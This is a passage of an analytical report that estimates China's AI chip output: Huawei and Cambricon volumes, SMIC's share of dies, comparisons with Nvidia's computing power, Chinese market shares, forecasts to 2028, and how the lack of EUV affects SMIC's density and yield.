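| 2025 | 600,000–650,000 dies | Huawei dies from Chinese fabs | J.P. Morgan, in 3DTested, 2025 | Forecast from wafers started |
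| 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | Cambricon's large chips | J.P. Morgan, in 3DTested, 2025 | Forecast from wafers started |
| 2025 | About 110,000 | Cambricon's Siyuan 590 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Annual report |
| 2025 | 1.65 million | Cards from all Chinese companies | IDC, in Khaleej Times, 2026 | Tally after the year's end |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei dies, stock included | Bloomberg, in Gulf News, September 2025 | Unnamed sources |
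| 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei chips | Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of memory supply |
| 2026 | 300,000–350,000 | Cambricon's large chips | J.P. Morgan, in 3DTested, 2025 | Forecast from wafers started |
| 2026 | 2.123 million | High-end chips from all Chinese companies | DIGITIMES, April 2026 | Forecast |
| 2026 | 5 million | Probably all AI chips sold in China | Deutsche Bank's expert, in Zafar, July 2026 | Expert opinion |

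The estimates for all Chinese companies differ mainly because the sources count different classes of chip. DIGITIMES's growth rate implies about 900,000 high-end chips in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million cards of every class. The difference between production and shipments matters less. Cambricon made about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025, and sold more than it made in 2024.

### One die, two dies or four

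Bloomberg's 1.6 million for 2026 looks like twice the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis gave for 2025, but Bloomberg was counting dies. A 910C takes two of them, so the conversion is:

1,600,000 dies ÷ 2 dies per package = 800,000 packages

That is about the same number of chips as in 2025. The details of the plan give a slightly lower total of 700,000 finished chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which would use exactly 1.6 million dies. Bloomberg's numbers include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so they overstate new production.

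By the same arithmetic, the sources disagree less about how many chips Huawei finished in 2025 than about how many of them had two dies. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs that year and up to 1 million dies. Each 910C has two dies, so the 910Cs would use 600,000, and up to 400,000 more could go into single-die 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 chips. Bernstein also forecast 700,000. SemiAnalysis estimates 805,000 chips, which would need about 1.46 million dies because it thinks most of them were 910Cs.

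Journalists sometimes confuse dies with finished chips. 3DTested says Huawei and Cambricon together could get more than a million Chinese-made accelerators in 2026. The article cites J.P. Morgan's forecasts of 800,000 to 850,000 Huawei dies and 300,000 to 350,000 Cambricon chips, which add up to more than a million only if each Huawei die is counted as a chip. If Huawei puts two dies in each chip, the total would be 700,000 to 775,000.

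Counting packages can also exaggerate growth. A 910C contains about 1,330 square millimetres of logic silicon, but an Ascend 950 has about 800. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei imply 88% more chips in 2026 than in 2025, but only about 50% more silicon.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei got around the foundry controls by ordering through an intermediary, Sophgo, which hid the real customer from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. The wafers carried the Ascend 910B die, which Huawei can package singly as a 910B or in pairs as a 910C.

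Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to the CSIS report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That would be enough for a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis later estimated more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, and the analyst Lennart Heim also estimated around 3 million dies. These higher estimates are consistent with the officials' figure, which was a minimum.

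In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out within nine months. It also believes that Huawei has kept using TSMC, through shell companies, to make chips for its network switches and general-purpose processors for its servers. These are not AI chips, but having TSMC make them frees capacity at SMIC for Ascend dies.

### What teardowns found

The Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to identify who made them, found TSMC dies inside the Ascend 910C. The chip also contained an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. At least in the samples examined, Huawei's leading chip of 2025 was a Chinese design that used Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

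A teardown can prove that some 910Cs contain TSMC dies, but a few samples can't establish what proportion do. McGuire suspects that most or all do because the Ascend 950 has a weaker design, which is indirect evidence.

There is even less public evidence about the Ascend 950. Epoch AI discusses a purported photograph of the 950PR that shows two computing dies in the middle and memory modules too far from them to be HBM, but a photograph cannot identify the foundry. The design is more informative, because the 950 uses smaller dies and Huawei therefore cannot use its old stock from TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, its latest 7 nm-class process. Unless Huawei has deceived TSMC again, each Ascend 950 therefore contains dies from a Chinese fab, which makes it much better evidence of Chinese production than the 910C.

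### How much of Huawei's output came from SMIC

Probably very little of the Ascend output in 2024 came from SMIC. SMIC only began to increase its production of Ascend dies in the third quarter, and J.P. Morgan estimates that it needs six months to process a wafer and that packaging and assembly take another two. A wafer started in July 2024 would therefore have become a finished chip in March 2025. Even if SMIC increased production earlier than this timeline suggests and supplied half of the dies in the second half of 2024, its share of the year's output would be only about a quarter.

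China's output is most uncertain for 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies to make them. SMIC need not have supplied any of these if TSMC made 2.9 million, but it must have supplied about 500,000 if TSMC made only 2 million.

Forecasts of SMIC's production suggest an upper limit on its share of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips. J.P. Morgan forecasts 600,000 to 650,000 dies, which would be 41 to 45% of the dies in those chips. The bank bases its count on the wafers SMIC starts, so some of these dies would have ended up in chips finished in 2026.

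SemiAnalysis expected much more from SMIC in 2025: 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. These figures must be for dies, which is how McGuire read them, because SemiAnalysis also says that Huawei could have finished no more than 1.175 million chips that year even with enough memory. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make as many as 1.2 million of the dies in the fourth quarter. After two months of packaging, most of those would have become 2026 chips. The other 300,000 would be about a fifth of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips, though the full million and a half would seem to be enough for all of them.

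If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 refers to chips with Chinese logic dies, they would make up a quarter of Huawei's output. A quarter is a reasonable central guess for 2025, though the share could be anywhere from zero to 45%.

SMIC's share should be far higher in 2026. In Epoch AI's forecast, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s make up 71% of Huawei's chips, and the 910Cs presumably use the last of the dies from TSMC. If Huawei finished only half of those 950s, SMIC's share would be 55%. If the TSMC dies have already run out and SMIC makes the 910C dies too, its share would be 100%.

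The table below combines these calculations with Cambricon's figures. The shares are rough estimates, and for 2026 everything depends on forecasts and company targets.

| Year | Huawei chips | Share with SMIC dies | Huawei chips with SMIC dies | Cambricon chips, probably from SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | No usable estimate | Apparently close to zero | Apparently close to zero | No usable estimate |
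| 2024 | 450,000–507,000 | 0–25%, probably near the bottom | 0–125,000 | About 25,000 |
| 2025 | About 800,000 | 0–45%, perhaps 25% | 0–360,000, perhaps 200,000 | About 110,000 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 55–100%, perhaps 70% | 0.5–1.5 million, perhaps 1.1 million | 300,000–500,000 |

The central guesses are that Chinese fabs made the dies for about 300,000 Huawei and Cambricon chips in 2025 and will make them for about 1.4 to 1.6 million in 2026. Huawei's total output less than doubles over the same period. Much of the growth in Chinese production comes from SMIC replacing TSMC as the supplier of dies, a change that Huawei's sales figures cannot show.

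It is harder to tell where other Chinese companies' chips are made. Excluding Huawei and Cambricon, IDC counted about 730,000 cards in 2025 from Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Some Chinese designers can still legally order simplified chips from TSMC, with up to 30 billion transistors on a 16 nm-class process. China's output in 2025 was therefore between about 300,000 AI chips, if foreign fabs made all 730,000, and about a million, many of them modest, if Chinese fabs made them all.

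## Whether China's output is marginal

Whether China is a marginal producer depends on the measure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power. Yet Chinese designers may supply nearly 90% of the high-end AI chips sold in China this year. The comparison with Nvidia helps show how much computing power China can build from its own production, while the home market share indicates how far Chinese buyers still rely on American suppliers.

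### Computing power compared with Nvidia's

A simple count of chips ignores differences in their processing power. Epoch AI corrects for this by converting chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. It divides the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies the result by the number of chips made.

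A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, since shorter numbers take less work. Epoch AI uses FP8, an eight-bit format, in which the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100-equivalents

The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8 directly, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. In the table below, the two totals are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The figures for the 950s come from applying its method, and the figure for the 910C is Huawei's total minus the figures for the 950s.

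| Chip | Number made | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei's share is therefore:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

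The 910C's larger dies give it a higher score than its successor, but TSMC probably made those dies, so the chip is weak evidence about Chinese fabs. Excluding the 910C, Huawei's output is about 540,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3% of Nvidia's, which is the better figure for testing Miller's claim.

Some of the 950s may also arrive late. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that large systems built on the 950DT were still in testing. He expected volume supply to begin around the end of the year, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. If Huawei finished none of the 320,000 before January, its total for 2026 would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

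Other Chinese companies may ship about a million AI chips in 2026, on the broadest counts. If those chips were as powerful on average as Huawei's, which is a generous assumption, China's total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of Nvidia's.

Comparing revenue gives a similar result. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. At that rate, the business would take in $356 billion a year. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI processors in the whole of 2026, which is 3.4% of that amount. Morgan Stanley estimates that all Chinese suppliers together will sell about $21 billion, or 5.9%, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, so these percentages are only roughly comparable with Epoch AI's figures.

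China's output can fairly be called marginal when measured by computing power, which is what AI companies buy chips for. Its share is larger in units. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship about 13% of the world's high-end AI accelerators in 2026, and it would be harsh to call that share marginal. DIGITIMES attributes the low share to poor yields at advanced nodes, unreliable supplies of HBM and the dominance of Nvidia's software.

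### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip could calculate if it always had data to work on. In practice it often has to wait for data from its own memory or from other chips.

Huawei's two new chips, the 950PR and the 950DT, have the same logic dies and so count for the same number of H100-equivalents. But the 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second to and from memory, and the 950PR only 1.6. The 950PR is therefore much slower at generating a language model's answers, because the chip has to reread the model from memory again and again. Huawei designed that chip mainly for processing the user's prompt, which takes more calculation and less memory traffic.

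Networking is Huawei's strongest area. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange data. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and a system due at the end of 2026 should link 8,192. At that size, Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so performance depends on where the chips sit in the system and whether the software can keep heavy traffic between neighbours. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

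Software has been Huawei's main weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, says the gap has narrowed over the past 18 months because new programming languages have made Nvidia's software, CUDA, less important (虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026)). He is promoting his company's chips, but DeepSeek's recent actions give his claim some support. It has released tools that let developers use the same code interface on Huawei and Nvidia chips, and it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), those chips will run finished models, and leading Chinese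 labs still do most of their training on Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent figures imply, mainly because of the software. But even if Huawei's networking made each of its chips twice as useful, relative to Nvidia's, as those figures imply, Huawei's share would still be under 8%.

### Chips that use only Chinese HBM

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output using only HBM from Chinese suppliers could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Unlike the 3.8% figure for 2026, which covers everything Huawei makes, this estimate excludes chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. It also excludes the 750,000 950PRs, which use another kind of memory.

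That leaves Huawei with only about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, which would provide roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power. By 2028 Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

Huawei gains so little on Nvidia because its chips fall further behind even as its memory supply improves. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to shrink to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

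Huawei does better when compared by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data to and from memory. By this measure, its chips with Chinese HBM would equal 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in total in 2026, with about four times the combined bandwidth of the 240,000 that would have Chinese HBM. That total would equal between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's output. Apart from a count of chips, this is the comparison most favourable to Huawei that can be made from Epoch AI's data.

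The 1% estimate is useful for judging how much Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM alone, but it understates what China can make without foreign parts. It leaves out the 950PR, whose memory probably comes from CXMT, a Chinese company. Adding the 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output.

### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's B300 can reach 13.5 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) in FP4, a four-bit format, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2 petaflops. The B300's memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second, only twice that of the 950DT.

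The 950DT also compares better with Nvidia's B300 when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but no more bandwidth per dollar. The assumption may be out of date, because The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%.

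Some analysts call the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 "by some measures", according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The comparison is reasonable for memory, since the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes, but it is wrong for arithmetic because the 950 has only about half the FP8 speed of either Nvidia chip.

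Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed to reach 17.5 times in 2027, close to McGuire's estimate of 17. One way to get 17.5 is to divide the 35 petaflops of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, by the Ascend 950's 2. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT should now arrive in early 2027 and the 960PR in the third quarter. Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the last. If so, the 960 would reach 4 petaflops, and Rubin's lead would fall to about nine times.

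A lead of about nine times is more realistic for much of 2027, if Huawei delivers the 960 on time and in volume. The lead would return to 17.5 times if Nvidia released a Rubin Ultra twice as fast as Rubin, but that now looks unlikely in 2027. Recent reports put the larger Rubin Ultra systems in 2028, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that the chip will reach only 38 petaflops.

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI expects it to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. By late 2028, Nvidia should be shipping its Feynman generation, which reportedly stacks logic dies. Huawei plans to do the same with Ascend chips in 2030, but with less dense transistors.

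### Shares of the Chinese market

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) gives the highest published estimate of the Chinese share, forecasting in August that Chinese designs would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. In June, TrendForce had forecast a 79% share of China's AI server market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) divides the 79% into 56% for chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon and 23% for chips that internet companies design for themselves.

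Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in 2026, with Chinese suppliers near 80%, according to Tom's Hardware. It estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025, and it expects Huawei to reach about 50% in 2026.

In September, Huawei's Xu said that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia in China on the data Huawei could count, though Nvidia's share was hard to measure. He gave no percentage and did not explain the method. The claim is plausible for legal sales. Nvidia told investors that its licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or less than $890 million. Huawei's forecast for 2026 implies about $3 billion a quarter. Smuggled Nvidia chips would narrow the gap, but Huawei has no reliable way to count them.

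All these figures describe what Chinese customers bought, not how much they wanted to buy. Bernstein estimated Chinese demand at $37 billion in 2025 and Chinese production at $16 billion, according to Aigazine, so local suppliers met 43% of demand. A news report that gotodistance copied into a web forum thread, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gives the same dollar figures but says the $16 billion was 58% of the market. Both percentages can be right if the 58% is a share of actual sales, which were well below demand because of a chip shortage.

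The ratio for 2026 is probably no better. Bernstein expects demand to reach $69 billion in 2027. If 2026 demand is halfway between the two years' figures, at $53 billion, Morgan Stanley's $21 billion of Chinese chips would cover about 40% of it. This rough estimate combines two banks' figures, but it is far below 90%.

| What the Chinese share measures | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards shipped | 41% | Over 50% | IDC for 2025; Deutsche Bank's expert for 2026 |
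| Sales in dollars | 58% | About 80% | Bernstein |
| AI server market | 66% | 79% | TrendForce, June |
| High-end AI chips | – | Nearly 90% | TrendForce, August |
| Demand in dollars | 43% | About 40% | Calculated from Bernstein and Morgan Stanley |

The estimates differ partly because the firms define the market differently. IDC counts cards of every class, while TrendForce's August figure covers only high-end chips. By August, TrendForce had also concluded that H200 shipments to China remained highly uncertain, which would lower its estimate of the foreign share. Nearly all of these figures group chips by who designed them, so they don't directly measure what Chinese fabs produce.

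### A large share of too few chips

A country's share of its own market can rise without its production growing. If Nvidia and AMD had shipped 90% fewer cards to China in 2025, the Chinese share in IDC's count would have been about 87% instead of 41%, without China making any more chips.

Chinese output has grown in 2026, but imports have also collapsed because of American restrictions and Beijing's pressure on buyers. By Miller's own measure, which compares Huawei's output with legal imports from Nvidia, China is no longer a marginal producer, but this is partly because those imports have collapsed.

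There are clear signs of a shortage. Xu said Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce and urged its suppliers to expand faster. The price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to 虎嗅网, which attributes the increases across Huawei's range mainly to the cost of HBM. Goldman Sachs says domestic chip production is the near-term constraint on data centres in China, where electricity is much less of a problem than in the rest of Asia. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between supply and demand for computing power is still widening.

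Huawei's output is small relative to the demand from individual buyers. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DT chips would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao expects China to have six or seven leading AI labs within two years, each needing a cluster of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 chips. Together they would need between 1.2 and 1.8 million chips, about as many as Huawei makes in a year.

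### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

Three forecasts give very different impressions of how long the shortage will last, mostly because they measure different things.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Compared with | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Chinese supply passes demand in 2028, at $91 billion against $88 billion | Chinese demand for AI chips | Better Chinese chips and fast growth in 7 nm capacity |
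| Goldman Sachs | Supply still 34% short in 2035 | Chinese demand for wafers at 7 nm and below | SMIC adds capacity every year, and its yield rises from 23% in 2026 to 75% in 2035 |
| Epoch AI | About 1% through 2028 | Nvidia's computing power | Huawei uses only Chinese HBM and gets 65 to 75% of what CXMT makes |

Bernstein is the most optimistic, forecasting that Chinese supply could pass domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech. The dollar figures for this forecast, which come from Aigazine and the forum post, require Chinese production to more than double in one year, from $39 billion in 2027 to $91 billion in 2028. In July 2025, Bernstein's *伯恩斯坦-中国AI芯片大报告* (2025) predicted that Chinese suppliers would hold 55% of the market by 2027 and that the shortage could end by then. The later forecast puts their share at 93% in 2028 but has the shortage lasting through 2027.

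Huawei's chairman, Xu, is less hopeful. He expects the worldwide shortage of AI chips to end around 2029 and thinks China's may last longer. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so Xu might want customers to expect a long wait, but he also knows the supply chain better than an outside analyst does.

Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nm and below, which are used for phone processors and other advanced chips as well as AI chips, to grow by 46% a year. That would cut the shortfall from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035 (Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026)). Demand in 2035 would be 619,000 wafers a month, according to Financial News (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*, a university's summary of the forecast, puts supply at 410,000.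 It adds that in the model, SMIC's monthly capacity grows by 30,000 to 50,000 wafers each year through 2031 and by 20,000 a year after that.

Those growth rates imply that supply in 2025 was about 9,300 wafers a month, a fifth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have by the end of that year. Goldman may be counting only the usable part of SMIC's output. With steady growth, Chinese fabs would meet about 15% of the demand for advanced wafers in 2028. Growth will probably be faster in the early years, but Bernstein's prediction that Chinese suppliers will meet all the demand for AI chips by then still seems implausible unless AI chips take most of the wafers.

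Bernstein's forecast is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. At $20,000 each, $91 billion would buy about 4.5 million AI chips. If Huawei kept half the market, it would have to make more than 2 million of them in 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for only about a million chips as powerful as the Ascend 960. To keep half the market, it would need another source of memory or much higher prices.

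The range is even wider after 2028. In one Epoch AI scenario, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, more than analysts expect. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030.

If Bernstein is right and China makes 4.5 million chips in 2028, each about as powerful as an H100, Chinese suppliers would meet all of China's demand with less than 5% of Nvidia's computing power. That would be enough because Bernstein expects Chinese customers to spend far less than Nvidia's do. It forecasts that they will spend $88 billion in all of 2028, slightly less than Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter of 2026.

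## How the missing tools limit wafers and yield

A fab's output of working dies is the number of wafers it starts, times the dies that fit on each wafer, times the yield. Refusing China tools could lower all three. Without EUV, SMIC has to put each wafer through more steps, any of which can ruin dies. It also cannot pack transistors as densely, so the same design takes up more of the wafer. A shortage of any one type of machine would limit how many wafers it can start. There is good evidence that the lack of EUV makes SMIC's process harder and its chips less dense, but it is much less certain whether SMIC is short of wafers.

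### Extra steps in place of EUV

The most detailed public evidence about SMIC's process comes from a phone chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut the chip open and compared it with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV.

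The tightest wiring in the Kirin has a pitch (the width of one line plus one gap) of 32.5 nm. An immersion machine can print lines of about 38 nm in a single exposure, a pitch of 76 nm. Splitting the pattern in two halves the pitch to 38 nm, and SMIC's next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are at or near this limit. To reach 32.5 nm, SMIC has to split the pattern in four. TSMC's tightest wiring on N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm, so splitting the pattern in two is enough. An EUV machine could in theory print a pitch of 26 nm in one exposure.

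SMIC does most of this splitting with deposition and etching machines rather than with repeated exposures. The lithography machine first prints widely spaced guide lines. A deposition machine coats them with a thin film, an etching machine removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the guides, and the fab then strips away the guides. Each guide leaves two thinner lines, or four if the fab repeats the process using those lines as guides. SMIC appears to make the Kirin's transistor fins this way, starting with guides 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. Separate exposures then cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

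Small errors build up over the patterning steps. In the Kirin's tightest layer, the wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, and the trenches that hold them narrow towards the bottom more than in the layers above. Every additional mask also has to line up with the ones before it. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that errors in edge position become more serious as multi-patterning gets more aggressive. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 for this reason.

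The extra steps also add time and expense. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many lithography hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process, still in development, costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer, the low yield raises the cost of each working die further.

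J.P. Morgan thinks SMIC needs eight months to finish an Ascend, while similar processes at TSMC take about three, according to Tom's Hardware. A slow fab can finish as many wafers a month as a fast one if it starts as many. But new capacity takes longer to produce any chips, and engineers who change an early step wait longer to find out whether it helped. The delay may also mean that wafers are waiting for a type of machine SMIC is short of, though nobody has published evidence of which one.

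The lack of EUV can't be the whole reason for SMIC's trouble at 7 nm, since TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without it by 2018. SemiAnalysis blames SMIC's poor yields on an immature process and the difficulty of making large dies, as well as on export controls. TSMC could also buy the best American etching, deposition and inspection machines, which the October 2022 rules denied to SMIC's advanced sites. The lack of EUV matters more at N+3, where SMIC has to split wiring layers in four to get a density that TSMC reached with less effort.

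### The ceiling on density

N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 but only about half the 224 million of N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A design that takes up 400 square millimetres on N3P would need nearly 800 on N+3, close to the largest die that a lithography machine can expose. Huawei can make a die that large, split the design across several smaller dies, or leave out part of it.

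A better process provides more than density. Apple's low-power phone core is 20% faster than the Kirin's fastest core at integer arithmetic, and uses 1 watt compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that advantage comes from Apple's better design, but STEEL Team and colleagues attribute part of it to newer TSMC processes that run at lower voltages.

SMIC can still make its chips somewhat denser without EUV. The same teardown estimates that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, but more wiring layers would have to be split in four. N+5 could reach about 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, at a much higher cost. TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

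The evidence that the tool controls work is strongest for chip density. Fortune (2024) cited a November 2024 Bloomberg report that Huawei was unlikely to get beyond 7 nm before 2026. Two years later, Huawei is making its best AI chips on a process that matches TSMC's N6. Low density makes chips weaker, but it reduces how many can be made only by making each die larger.

### Why large dies fail more often

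The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random. The chance that a die has none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. SMIC does not publish D, so the comparison below uses 0.2 as an illustration. A die of the Ascend 910C has an area of about 665 square millimetres, or 6.65 square centimetres, and a die of the Ascend 950 about 400, or 4:

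910C: exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = exp(−1.33) ≈ 26%

950: exp(−4 × 0.2) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 45%

Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer around its edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer is π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A), with A now in square millimetres. It gives 80 dies for the 910C and 143 for the 950, and each chip needs two dies.

| Per wafer, with 0.2 defects per cm² | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
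|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies | 21 | 64 |
| Two-die packages, before packaging losses | About 10.6 | About 32 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 8.4 | 16 |

The 950's dies are only 40% smaller than the 910C's, but each wafer produces three times as many chips. The last row uses Epoch AI's ratings of 0.79 H100-equivalents for a 910C and 0.51 for a 950. Each 950 is about a third less powerful, but a wafer of 950s provides nearly twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

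The formula can underestimate the yield of usable chips. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies without defects than random scatter would, and a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a lesser product. The formula can also overestimate yield, because a die with no defects can still miss its target for speed or voltage.

### What is known about SMIC's yield

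Published assessments of yield for SMIC's 7 nm-class processes vary widely. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* initially estimated that the yield could be as low as 15%. In 2023, SemiAnalysis compared the same processor core in phone chips from SMIC and Samsung, found that the two were about equal in speed and power, and attributed this partly to SMIC's good yield. In 2025, it called SMIC's yields poor.

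These judgements may not conflict, because a process can be good enough for phone chips but not for AI chips. Epoch AI gives the example of the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the defect density (D) is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives a yield of 18% for a 910C die and 35% for a 950 die.

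More recent figures for AI chips lie between 20 and 40%:

| Yield | What it describes | Where it comes from | Implied defects per cm², for a 910C die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cambricon's chips at SMIC | Tom's Hardware | 0.24 |
| 30% | SMIC's AI chips at the end of 2025 | Morgan Stanley forecast, in Wccftech | 0.18 |
| Nearly 40% | Ascend 910C | AcademicJobs | 0.14 |

Only the Cambricon figure, from Tom's Hardware, clearly describes chips in production at SMIC. Cambricon's value in the last column is based on a guess that its dies are as large as the 910C's. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took the Morgan Stanley forecast from an excerpt posted on social media. The highest figure, from AcademicJobs' *Chinese Scientists Achieve Breakthrough*, is the least reliable. The article reports that SMIC doubled the 910C's yield from 20%, but TechInsights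 found TSMC dies in the 910Cs it took apart, so a yield for that chip may not describe SMIC's wafers.

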